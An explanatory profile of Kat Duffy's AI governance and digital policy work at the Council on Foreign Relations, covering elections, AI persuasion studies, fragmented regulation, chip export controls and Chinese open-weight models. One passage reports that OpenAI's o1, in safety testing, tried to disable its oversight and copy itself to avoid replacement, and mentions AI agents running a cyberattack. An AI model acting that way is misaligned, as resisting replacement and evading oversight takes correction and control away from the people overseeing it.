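# Kat Duffy on AI governance and digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations

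## Duffy's role at the Council and her work on trust and safety

Kat Duffy is senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US foreign policy think tank and membership organization. She joined in 2023, and most of her public work since then has been about artificial intelligence: how institutions come to control it, how the United States competes with China over it, and who should test the most advanced models. She also directs LEAD AI, a CFR program that studies how AI is used in practice.

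The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) takes no institutional positions on policy, and its fellows publish under their own names. Duffy's arguments therefore represent only her own views and, often, those of her co-authors. *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow* describes her job as research and writing, with some maintenance work. She contributes to the Net Politics blog and oversees updates to the Cyber Operations Tracker, a public record of state-sponsored hacking.

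A few terms recur throughout her work. AI governance means the laws, standards, contracts and institutional practices that steer how people build and use AI, so a hospital's purchasing contract can count as governance. Deployment means putting an AI system to use in a real setting, such as a bank or a government office. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Trust and safety, the field Duffy worked on just before she joined CFR, is what online platforms do to prevent and respond to abuse, fraud and other harm to their users.

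Before that she worked mainly on digital rights. At the State Department and in nonprofit organizations she oversaw more than $100 million in foreign aid and philanthropic money for democracy and rights programs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' biography, *Kat Duffy*. Some of this work paired activists at high risk with private cybersecurity firms. She also sat for five years on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which helps technology companies respect free expression and privacy when governments press them to hand over user data, take down content or restrict communications. Her Atlantic Council biography, *Kat Duffy*, credits her with helping to bring in more nongovernmental groups and a wider range of them. Her work relied on grants, partnerships and voluntary commitments. Legislation seems to have played a smaller part, which may be one reason she later looked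 beyond it for AI governance.

### The Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web

Duffy's last post before CFR was directing the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. About forty people from technology companies, universities, civil society groups and philanthropy took part in the five-month project, and they published *Scaling Trust on the Web* in June 2023. Duffy signed the opening note, but the findings are the group's and do not represent any one member's opinion.

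The group started from the premise that whatever happens offline will also happen online, and that no technology has ever ended racism or the struggle for power. A free society has to tolerate some of the resulting harm. The amount depends partly on companies' choices about design, rules and revenue, and trust and safety staff work on those choices.

Cybersecurity staff defend a platform against outside attackers, while trust and safety staff deal with harm that arises from people using it. Trust and safety work usually begins with spam, according to Techdirt's *Important And Needed New Report*, and soon extends to harassment, child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement. The Task Force described the routine as a loop of detecting a problem, enforcing a rule, measuring the result and documenting it.

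For most of its history, trust and safety work stayed inside a few American companies, and practitioners learned it through private contacts. By 2023 that was changing. A professional association had opened in 2020, at least four new conferences started in 2022, and universities had begun to teach the subject. The Task Force welcomed the change because a small company or an outside researcher could now learn what the large platforms had learned through difficult experience. It was also concerned that the field's idea of harm is heavily American and that formal credentials could exclude people whose experience the field needs. Most of the more than 100,000 people in trust and safety are content moderators, many of whom work for contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines and face a high risk of depression and post-traumatic stress.

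The Task Force argued that companies spend too little on trust and safety because they do not bear the full social cost of the harm that occurs on their platforms. Chief executives also cannot easily tell whether their safety teams are effective, since the industry has no standard measure. A team whose successes are invisible looks like a pure expense, and companies laid off many trust and safety workers in 2022 and 2023. Regulation could change these incentives, especially the European Union's Digital Services Act, but several members feared that companies would do only what auditors check.

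The recommendations mostly address philanthropic foundations, an odd audience for a report about some of the richest companies in the world. Two philanthropies, Schmidt Futures and the Hewlett Foundation, paid for the project. The Task Force asked for free moderation tools for small platforms, a common scale for rating harms, and university courses outside the United States and Europe, all of which foundations can fund. But foundations can't do much to make corporate boards care about trust and safety, and the Task Force had called the lack of outside pressure on boards perhaps the most important gap.

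In a recommendation that bears directly on what Duffy wrote next, the Task Force proposed centers for online harms similar to cybersecurity's information sharing and analysis centers, through which competing companies can warn each other about attacks. It suggested elections as a pilot.

The Task Force expected that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) would mainly reduce the money, time and skill needed to make convincing material in bulk for influence operations or fraud. Moderators would face longer queues of fakes that were harder to spot. The Task Force worried particularly about video and voice, reasoning that people had learned to be wary of online text but not of moving pictures. It thought the technology could also help moderators, for instance by catching spam quickly or by supplying decent filters in languages that companies neglect. Human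 judgment would still be necessary, though perhaps at different points in the process.

### Elections and the evidence on AI persuasion

In January 2024, Duffy and Katie Harbath, a Task Force contributor who had run elections policy at Facebook, published "Defending the Year of Democracy" in *Foreign Affairs*. The article discussed how to protect the more than eighty elections due that year from hostile actors. The Task Force had identified much of the reason for concern six months earlier: synthetic content was becoming cheap to produce just as platforms were dismissing the staff who dealt with it, and companies had no standing channel for warning each other.

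A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) concluded that AI-assisted disinformation had clearly spread in 2024 without substantially destabilizing democracy, but conceded that the reason was not entirely clear. Users may have become more discerning, or fact-checkers and platforms may have done their jobs better. The quiet year supports calls to defend elections if such defenses blunted the threat, but suggests the alarm was overstated if the fakes would never have moved many votes anyway. No one can observe how 2024 would have gone without the defenses, so it is hard to know which is true.

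Experiments help a little here because they measure how far AI moves people's views when nobody intervenes. PsyPost reported in *AI can change political opinions* that, in trials with US voters, a chatbot conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

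Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again, while a control group chatted about something nonpolitical. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for their research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than every group of humans.

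| Human persuaders | Shift they produced over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they improved by only 1 point, which could be chance. Without limits, the AI sent replies of about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

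That is in tension with the Task Force's idea that people already read online text critically. The Task Force was worried about video, but even in plain text, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence a person and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

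When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the attitude experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after one month. So a conversation could plausibly still matter on polling day if it took place in the last weeks of a campaign, but probably not if it took place the previous winter.

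All these studies also assume that voters will engage with the argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) dropped that assumption. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups: one used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, one used an ordinary chatbot, and one used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

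Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. This seems right for the case they tested, a general-purpose assistant with a hidden agenda on one issue, but it is less reassuring about a campaign that writes to voters first. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that campaigns in the 2026 US midterms were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Still, a voter has to reply, and keep replying for a quarter of an hour. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked in actual politics for persuasion on the scale of the experiments and found no evidence of it.

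The fear of 2023 and 2024 has therefore proved right about what the technology can do, but much less accurate about what it would do to elections. The defensive side of Duffy's work holds up better than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure can matter more than skill in mass persuasion, and that platforms still limit exposure by checking who their users are. Keeping fake accounts away from voters is ordinary trust and safety work, and it doesn't depend on voters getting better at spotting false claims.

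Labels look weaker, since studies so far have not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. The Task Force had listed watermarks and other marks of digital origin as a subject for research. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that intent reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues studied.

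### Chairing discussions at CFR

A fair amount of Duffy's visible work at CFR is moderating discussions. In May 2025 she chaired a public panel, *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer; and her colleague Adam Segal, who directed CFR's digital and cyberspace policy program. She asked them about the risks of the next two or three years, then the opportunities, and finally the one policy change each would make if they could do it instantly. When Hurd used the terms "spoofing" and "on prem," she stopped him to have them explained.

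The panelists worried about different things. Clark distinguished cheap help for ordinary hackers from a rarer and more serious danger in biology, where he thought models could already assist experts and teach novices. Hurd talked about Ukraine and about $20,000 drones destroying $6 million radars. Segal considered uncertainty itself a risk, because a government that believes it is running out of time may act rashly. When the panel discussed opportunities, it soon turned to purchasing. Clark complained that selling to the US government is bafflingly hard even when officials want the product, and Duffy noted that the panel had taken twenty-one minutes to reach the word "procurement." Hurd wanted an AI system that each agency could wall off from everyone else.

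Duffy gave her own view of AI at an earlier event, a Council on Foreign Relations conference for term members in late 2023. Her remarks there are better evidence of what she believes than the questions she asks as a chair. In a session titled *How Artificial Intelligence is Reshaping Our World*, she told the audience that people tend to discuss AI as a vertical, meaning a sector of its own. She thinks of it "very much as a lateral," something that cuts across foreign affairs, the economy and people's careers. The panel covered a similar range, with one speaker each on business, defense, and democracy and rights.

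## Why Duffy expects AI to be governed where it is used

In February 2024 Duffy appeared on *The President's Inbox*, a CFR podcast, to discuss whether the United States could lead the world in regulating AI. She spent most of the interview on how Washington could barely regulate AI at home.

In the transcript CFR published, Duffy compared how China, the European Union and the United States govern AI. China regulated its models strongly. The European Union passed laws centered on rights and risk, which changed what companies did elsewhere because its market is so large. The US Congress had not even passed a federal privacy law, so American companies mostly governed AI themselves. Duffy objected that corporate governance exists to manage risk to investors and may even work against managing risk to society. She expected the market to neglect whatever brings a poor return, such as languages with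 little presence online, and thought government should fill those gaps.

With Congress inactive, most of the work fell to the executive branch, and Duffy worried that two Supreme Court cases would weaken it. One concerned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Without it, she said, every question about a future AI law might have to go to a lower court, and judges would give different answers. The other case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, concerned how hard officials may push social media companies to remove posts. She feared that an unclear standard would scare officials out of talking to technology companies, and had heard from colleagues in government that this was already happening.

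The Court overturned the Chevron doctrine in June 2024. In the same week it rejected the *Murthy* suit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so the line between persuasion and coercion remained about as unclear as before. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, one of the few federal constraints Duffy had been able to list. Within a year of the interview, federal agencies had become a much less promising source of AI governance.

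She was more hopeful about American leadership abroad. CFR's *The President's Inbox Recap* opens with the point that the United States is behind its peers in regulating AI. Duffy agreed that it was behind on legislation, but she saw governance as "creating incentives as well as creating constraints," and legislation as only one way to do that. She argued that guardrails don't necessarily slow innovation, since clear limits can also direct investment and reduce waste. Abroad, the United States could help connect the 30 percent of the world without internet access (China had done much of this work in Africa) and help engineers from poorer countries take part in the bodies that set technical standards. A UN treaty or a G7 agreement would be important too, but she did not think American influence depended on one.

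### The argument from fragmentation

Duffy returns to the international question in CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, an article for *World Politics Review* that looks back on 2025. She starts by saying that anyone waiting for global AI governance may wait a long time. The EU, China, US states and dozens of other governments are writing incompatible rules, and she does not regard this regulatory fragmentation as a failure. She limits her claim to the adoption of AI, setting aside infrastructure such as chips and data centers.

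Duffy argues that AI can't transform much until institutions adopt it at scale, and that they adopt it for particular purposes. A bank uses it to decide who gets credit, a laboratory to develop diagnostics, a city to choose its investments and a hospital to rethink patient care. The debate has mostly been about general questions, such as how to prevent bias or ensure transparency, but these become more specific where AI is used and affects people. Transparency, for example, means something different to a borrower whom the bank has turned down than to a doctor reading a scan.

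Duffy concludes that governance will increasingly emerge in these institutions. She says large-scale adoption "may represent the best opportunity" to determine whether AI spreads useful innovation or discrimination, and that it at least deserves close attention.

The prediction that rules will diverge is stronger than the conclusion about who will control AI. A hospital may have little power over the effects of the AI used there. It can refuse a diagnostic tool, limit it to certain patients or require a doctor to check every result, but it usually cannot change how the developer trained the underlying model and may not be able to find out how it was trained. The argument therefore works better for harms that depend on how an institution uses a system than for harms that come from the system itself.

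### The global AI summits and looser cooperation

The series of intergovernmental AI summits that began in 2023 is the best test of Duffy's claim about global coherence. A week before the first summit, at the CFR conference for term members, she said the nonprofit Global Partners Digital had counted forty-seven multilateral initiatives on AI governance. She also urged the audience to ask why the discussion was about existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival, rather than "existent risk," the harm AI already does.

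The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 focused on frontier models. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), attending countries agreed on a declaration calling for joint action on safety. In Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies added voluntary safety commitments.

The Paris summit in February 2025 was less harmonious. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed its declaration, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused for very different reasons. Britain wanted more practical detail on global governance and more about national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, according to Hallam (2025) in *US, UK decline to sign Paris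 AI summit declaration*.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States endorsed the declaration, which had 89 signatories, including China, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety toward adoption and development, and infers from the American endorsement that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. The meetings have grown from about 100 participants at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027.

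Duffy's prediction looks right so far. None of the four summits produced a binding rule, and Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance.

There are other options between a global body and a set of unconnected national rules. A working paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) also considered some fragmentation inevitable, but it advised policymakers to design several arrangements and try to reconcile them. Writing in the journal *Global Policy*, Kemp and his co-authors similarly thought a well-designed central institution could help with a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They advised watching whether the existing arrangements organize themselves or prove inadequate.

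One practical example is *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Kyosovska, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026), which reports on a meeting whose participants wanted to map existing frameworks and build on them, and saw disclosure as the basis for making voluntary frameworks work. Duffy could accept nearly all of this. Her 2024 remarks about standards bodies and her years on the board of the Global Network Initiative suggest that she already values cooperation without a central authority. But then the advice to embrace fragmentation is incomplete, because someone has to reconcile the rules, and a company that has learned to navigate incompatible ones may have little reason to want that.

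### Deployment decisions as governance decisions

Duffy's program, LEAD AI, is built on the same idea. The central claim of CFR's *LEAD AI* page is that "deployment decisions are governance decisions," and the page also describes AI deployment as foreign policy. The program brings together company executives, engineers, government officials and civil society leaders. It studies what trustworthy use looks like in practice and whether that could set American AI apart from other countries' products. It also examines how development and adoption at scale affect national security, what new forms of governance AI needs, and how policy experts and technologists can learn from one another. The MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Hewlett Foundation fund the program.

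The claim is useful because it draws attention to people who may not think of themselves as governing anything. For example, a procurement officer who accepts a supplier's standard terms has decided how much the institution will know about the system. But a decision can count as governance even if it is made badly or the people it affects have no say in it.

*How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2026, collects short forecasts by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues. In her part, "Two Tracks, No Map," Duffy expected policy debates to swing between how to carry out new rules and what autonomous systems mean for law and power. China's amended Cybersecurity Law had become enforceable on January 1, and Illinois would require employers to disclose AI-driven decisions from the same month. She listed June as the start date for Colorado's AI Act, and August for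 California's content labels and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Colorado had already postponed its act once, and the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk requirements. This uncertain timetable lends some support to Duffy's observation that carrying out technology policy is much harder than drafting it. Duffy attached the EU's maximum fine, €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover, to the high-risk requirements, but that fine applies to practices the EU act bans outright. The maximum for breaching the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3 percent.

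In the more theoretical debate, she asked who is responsible for what an AI system does. Legislators could treat AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as legal actors with duties or as legal persons with rights. She noted that countries might answer differently and permissive ones could attract investment, much as offshore financial centers attract capital.

### An illustration: one credit system in three places

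A hypothetical company sells the same AI system for assessing loan applications to banks in Spain, Colorado and South Korea. The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation* describes South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, as the first binding comprehensive AI law in the Asia-Pacific region. The table lists the main duties in each place but omits the start dates, which are changing.

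| Bank's location | Duties of the seller and the bank |
|---|---|
| Spain | The EU AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. The seller must manage risks, examine its data for bias and document the system. The bank must assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. |
| Colorado | The state's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires both to take reasonable care against discrimination. Refused applicants get an explanation and a chance to appeal. Federal credit law separately requires the bank to give its reasons. |
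| South Korea | The AI Basic Act classes loan screening as high-impact. It requires risk management, human oversight and, where technically feasible, an explanation of results. |

The laws overlap considerably but leave many practical matters open. None of them sets the minimum score for a loan or the acceptable number of wrongly refused applicants. The bank can secure the right in its contract to test the system on different groups of borrowers and to be told of model changes before they take effect. The contract can also settle whether the seller may train on the bank's data and which of them pays if a borrower sues. These are the unglamorous decisions Duffy has in mind, and they could easily affect more borrowers than a summit declaration does.

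But the borrower is not a party to the contract. The bank and the seller will protect themselves first, and a small bank may have to accept whatever terms the seller offers. Duffy complained in 2024 that corporate governance manages investors' risk and neglects society's, a complaint that applies to purchasing departments as well as to AI developers. Contracts seem likely to protect borrowers only where the bank faces legal risk or the borrower has a legal right to challenge the result.

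The example also helps address the worry that companies will flee strict rules. According to United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage*, developers who find one country's audits too burdensome may move their work to a less restrictive country. That is a serious problem for rules on development, but rules on use are harder to escape, because a bank that wants Spanish customers must follow the rules that apply in Spain wherever the seller's engineers live.

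A seller can still stay out of the market. Writers in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argue that divergent rules hurt small firms most because only large firms can afford to comply everywhere. The writers cite Meta's delayed launch of AI tools in the EU. A seller could instead build one product to the strictest standard and sell it everywhere. In 2024, Duffy described European law as having roughly this effect. Products would then become more alike even if the rules stayed fragmented.

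Duffy's colleague Vinh Nguyen, writing in the same January collection, offers some of the strongest evidence against relying on deployers. He reports that more than 80 percent of US workers use AI systems their employers have not approved, which means the employers never decided to deploy them. He also reports that more than 80 percent of critical infrastructure enterprises in the United States, Britain and Germany have put AI-generated code into use, even though 70 percent rate its security risk as moderate or high. Nguyen wants monitoring of AI use and mandatory code reviews, which would at least let institutions see what they are supposed to govern.

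### Dangers that arise before deployment

Rules on use also come too late for some dangers. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, a hospital's careful contract for the same model won't stop that novice. The problem is worse with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because there may be no contract.

In her January forecast, Duffy wrote that OpenAI's o1 model, during safety testing, tried to disable its oversight mechanism and copy itself to avoid replacement. The tests were designed to provoke such behavior, but they took place in development, before any bank or hospital had to decide whether to use the model. She also cited Anthropic's disclosure that AI agents had carried out 80 to 90 percent of a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack. In that case, the attackers deployed the AI themselves and did not want to be governed.

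The concern had grown by the autumn of 2026. In CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, Duffy's colleague Chris McGuire mentions warnings from leading AI companies that humans could soon lose control of advanced models, though he considers a US-China agreement extremely unlikely for now. A week later Connor Martin, another CFR fellow, assessed the safety accord that companies had signed at the White House. He writes in CFR's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord includes independent evaluators and board oversight but does not compel any company to adopt them.

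When students asked Duffy in October 2026, through CFR's education site, whether she feared that AI would end humanity, she said no. She worried instead that a few people and companies would gather too much power, and that criminals, militias and hackers would use AI to work faster and on a larger scale. But procurement contracts don't bind hackers either, so the objection stands even if she is right about extinction.

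The fragmentation article avoids part of the difficulty because its claim is limited to adoption. Duffy and several co-authors have also proposed an independent regulator to test frontier models, which suggests she does not expect deployers to govern AI alone. Governance at the point of use can determine whether a bank treats borrowers fairly, but if a model is dangerous in anyone's hands, someone has to act before it reaches users.

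### State governments and federal preemption

Duffy told the students that in most countries the national government runs education, health care and law enforcement, while in the United States much of this belongs to the states. She concluded that state and local decisions will determine how AI enters the systems most Americans deal with every day. Her examples were software on a school laptop, insurers' decisions about health care, and facial recognition by local police. She thought state and local control gave young people a realistic way to get involved, since a student can reach a state legislator or a school board more easily than a federal agency.

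The school and police examples are convincing. The insurance example is only partly so, because Medicare is a federal program and federal law shields many large employers' health plans from state insurance rules. State and local officials seem to want to prepare for governing AI. More than 470 people from forty-seven states and US territories registered for CFR's *Global Rules and Risks Shaping AI Policy* (2026), a November webinar for such officials.

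Congress could take away much of this role through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It has considered doing so, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges and Congress has to pass the framework. On October 1, 2026, Duffy wrote that the federal government had not taken on the governance of AI and that the states had an opening.

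Preemption would affect some of her examples more than others. The December order told the drafters not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Under a law with those exceptions, a state could probably still decide which software its schools buy and whether its police use facial recognition, because it would be acting as a customer. But it could lose much of its power over private lenders and insurers. In the credit example, federal law would still require the Colorado bank to give its reasons, but the state's duty of care and right of appeal could disappear. The borrower's protection would then depend more on the contract between the bank and the seller, in which the borrower has no say.

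## Duffy on competition with China and what American AI leadership needs

Duffy's interest in how people use AI also shapes her view of China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot that rivaled ChatGPT and had apparently cost far less to develop, and American technology stocks fell sharply. Michael Froman, the president of CFR, asked several fellows what had happened and what it meant for US policy. Froman (2025) published their answers, including two paragraphs from Duffy, in *DeepSeek*.

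The argument was about export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and related technology to China and some other countries. The controls are meant to slow Chinese innovation, especially anything that would help China's military catch up, as CFR explained when introducing a podcast on the subject. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs the best ones. DeepSeek said it had relied more on weaker chips.

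DeepSeek's model was also open-weight, so anyone could download and adapt it. With a closed model, users have to go through the developer's service. Running an open-weight model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did.

### The DeepSeek comment

Duffy wrote that American developers concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and ever larger models, while most countries mainly want AI that is useful soon. Existing chips and open models can meet much of that demand. If the United States keeps Chinese developers short of computing power, she argued, they will have to do more with less, and China may take the lead in low-cost, energy-efficient AI. Many governments and entrepreneurs would find this far more attractive than what she called the American "compute or bust" mindset.

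Sebastian Elbaum, CFR's technologist in residence, gave some evidence that scarcity leads to efficiency. He thought limited hardware had probably driven some of DeepSeek's gains. Its engineers programmed their chips at a very low level to get around slow data transfer, a step they wouldn't have needed with Nvidia's latest products. They also let the model improve through trial and error without human intervention. The low-level programming is plainly a response to limited hardware, but the trial-and-error method would have appealed to a laboratory with any budget.

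Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative, replied to people who thought DeepSeek had proved the controls useless. Some observers suspected that DeepSeek had a covert supply of advanced chips, he wrote, while others thought it had innovated around the shortage. Either way, it had almost certainly benefited from enforcement loopholes that the government could in theory close. Doshi thought it was too early to say that the United States should weaken the controls, and that the full facts might even favor strengthening them. Michael Horowitz, another fellow, added that controls generally just buy time.

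Duffy and Doshi disagree less than it may seem, because she had not called for weaker controls. She identified a drawback of the policy, and he said the evidence so far did not justify reversing it. The controls did have loopholes, and these have persisted. Haslam (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, reported as recently as November 2026 that restricted hardware had turned up in China.

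Meanwhile, the Trump administration relaxed the policy. In 2025 it reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and it later moved to allow the more powerful H200. In his January 2026 collection with colleagues, Chris McGuire estimated that the looser rules could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Duffy's prediction is now harder to test because the pressure she was worried about eased.

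### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

Chinese models have become good enough to compete. According to SemiAnalysis, a DeepSeek model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. Most estimates of the lag for 2026 are shorter. Epoch AI calculates an average lag from its index of model capability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates one from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* discusses a model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. Zvi Mowshowitz was more skeptical about the same model in *On Kimi K3*. The most recent figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

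| Estimate | What it compares with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Interconnects | Open or Chinese models after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
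| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, December 3, 2026 | 177 days |

Ergo is the best American open-weight model, but it is nearly three months behind the best foreign one. A government that wants to run a strong model on its own machines has to accept that lag if it insists on an American model, which is close to what Duffy feared.

The evidence on price is less clear. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed American model. These prices are per token, a short piece of text, so a model that needs more tokens for the same job costs more than its listed price suggests. Mowshowitz observed that Moonshot's published scores for the earlier Kimi K3 all came from its maximum setting, which typically used many more tokens than the leading American models did in similar tests. For routine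 work, the savings can still be large. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are often good enough and can cost up to fifty times less than frontier ones (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

It is also doubtful how much of this progress came from scarcity. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster capacity and China had 15 percent. Chinese developers are only a few months behind with a fifth of the computing power, but Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to scaling up familiar ingredients such as data and algorithms, and Mowshowitz thinks it is partly distilled, meaning that Moonshot trained it on the output of other models. Distillation is cheap because another company has already paid to develop the original model. If Chinese developers rely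 on it heavily, their efficiency depends on American companies continuing to build the large models Duffy thought most countries did not need.

The evidence is weakest on adoption abroad, partly because people can run a downloaded model without telling its developer. Axios quotes a software executive who saw open-weight use surge in the second quarter of 2026, but he was talking about businesses that found the flagship models too expensive. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to work on a phone without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. Both examples support Duffy's premise that useful AI need not be enormous, but neither shows anyone choosing Chinese AI.

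Price and openness may not decide which AI models companies choose. Adam Segal pointed out in the January collection that companies also consider whether a model works with their existing payment, security and identification systems and with local privacy law. Many countries, especially in Europe, are talking about reducing their dependence on both the United States and China.

The stronger challenge to Duffy is that a lead of a few months can matter a great deal. McGuire credited export controls with helping American firms build a seven-month lead, and called them the only American tool that can slow China's AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. That gives time to fix software before an adversary can attack it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers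 and has an interest in the controls, but a country can reasonably want such a lead even if a farmer in Kenya gets no benefit from it. Duffy is concerned with winning users and McGuire with holding back a military rival, and the same policy could achieve one goal but not the other.

### Infrastructure and the American "full stack"

Duffy complains about "compute or bust," but she still considers chips and data centers important. Responding to President Trump's AI Action Plan in July 2025 in Brandt, Duffy and colleagues, *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump’s AI Action Plan*, she welcomed more domestic production capacity and a larger National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to shared computing. She also supported federal incentives for "full stack" exports, in which American firms sell chips, cloud services and models as a package. She admitted that the incentives could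 be controversial but thought they would help these firms compete with China's heavily subsidized products.

Her colleague Jonathan Hillman explained that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers have done well abroad despite security concerns because they offer hardware, software, training and financing as a package, and in some small developing economies theirs is the only offer. This qualifies the DeepSeek argument, because a free model is of limited use to a ministry that has nowhere to run it.

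Duffy objected to the plan's diplomacy. She thought it treated even longstanding allies as markets to capture, while the State Department had just fired many of its technology experts and the United States was leaving institutions such as UNESCO that try to shape AI. India and the European Union want to depend less on any foreign supplier, American or Chinese, so they were likely to respond badly to a sales pitch about American supremacy.

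Some analysts would give infrastructure much more weight than Duffy does. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that it will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Which emphasis is better depends largely on how the technology develops. Segal describes a scenario in which advanced models still need enormous amounts of energy and computing power and also begin to improve themselves. Countries that had settled for adequate AI might then never catch up. If progress is slower or cheaper methods keep spreading, Duffy's emphasis on widespread use looks better. She also wants more computing power, but she doesn't say in either of these texts how much would be enough.

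### "Starving Science"

Two months before the Action Plan, Duffy and Elbaum (2025) argued in *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI* that American leadership in AI depends on research outside AI. They criticized the government for protecting AI research while cutting the rest of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university science.

They gave two main reasons. First, AI is built on work in fields such as networking, data management and programming languages that is not budgeted as AI research. Second, AI is most valuable when people who know chemistry, biology or engineering apply it to their own problems. They wrote that cutting those fields while protecting AI is like buying a world-class supercomputer and giving it nothing meaningful to solve.

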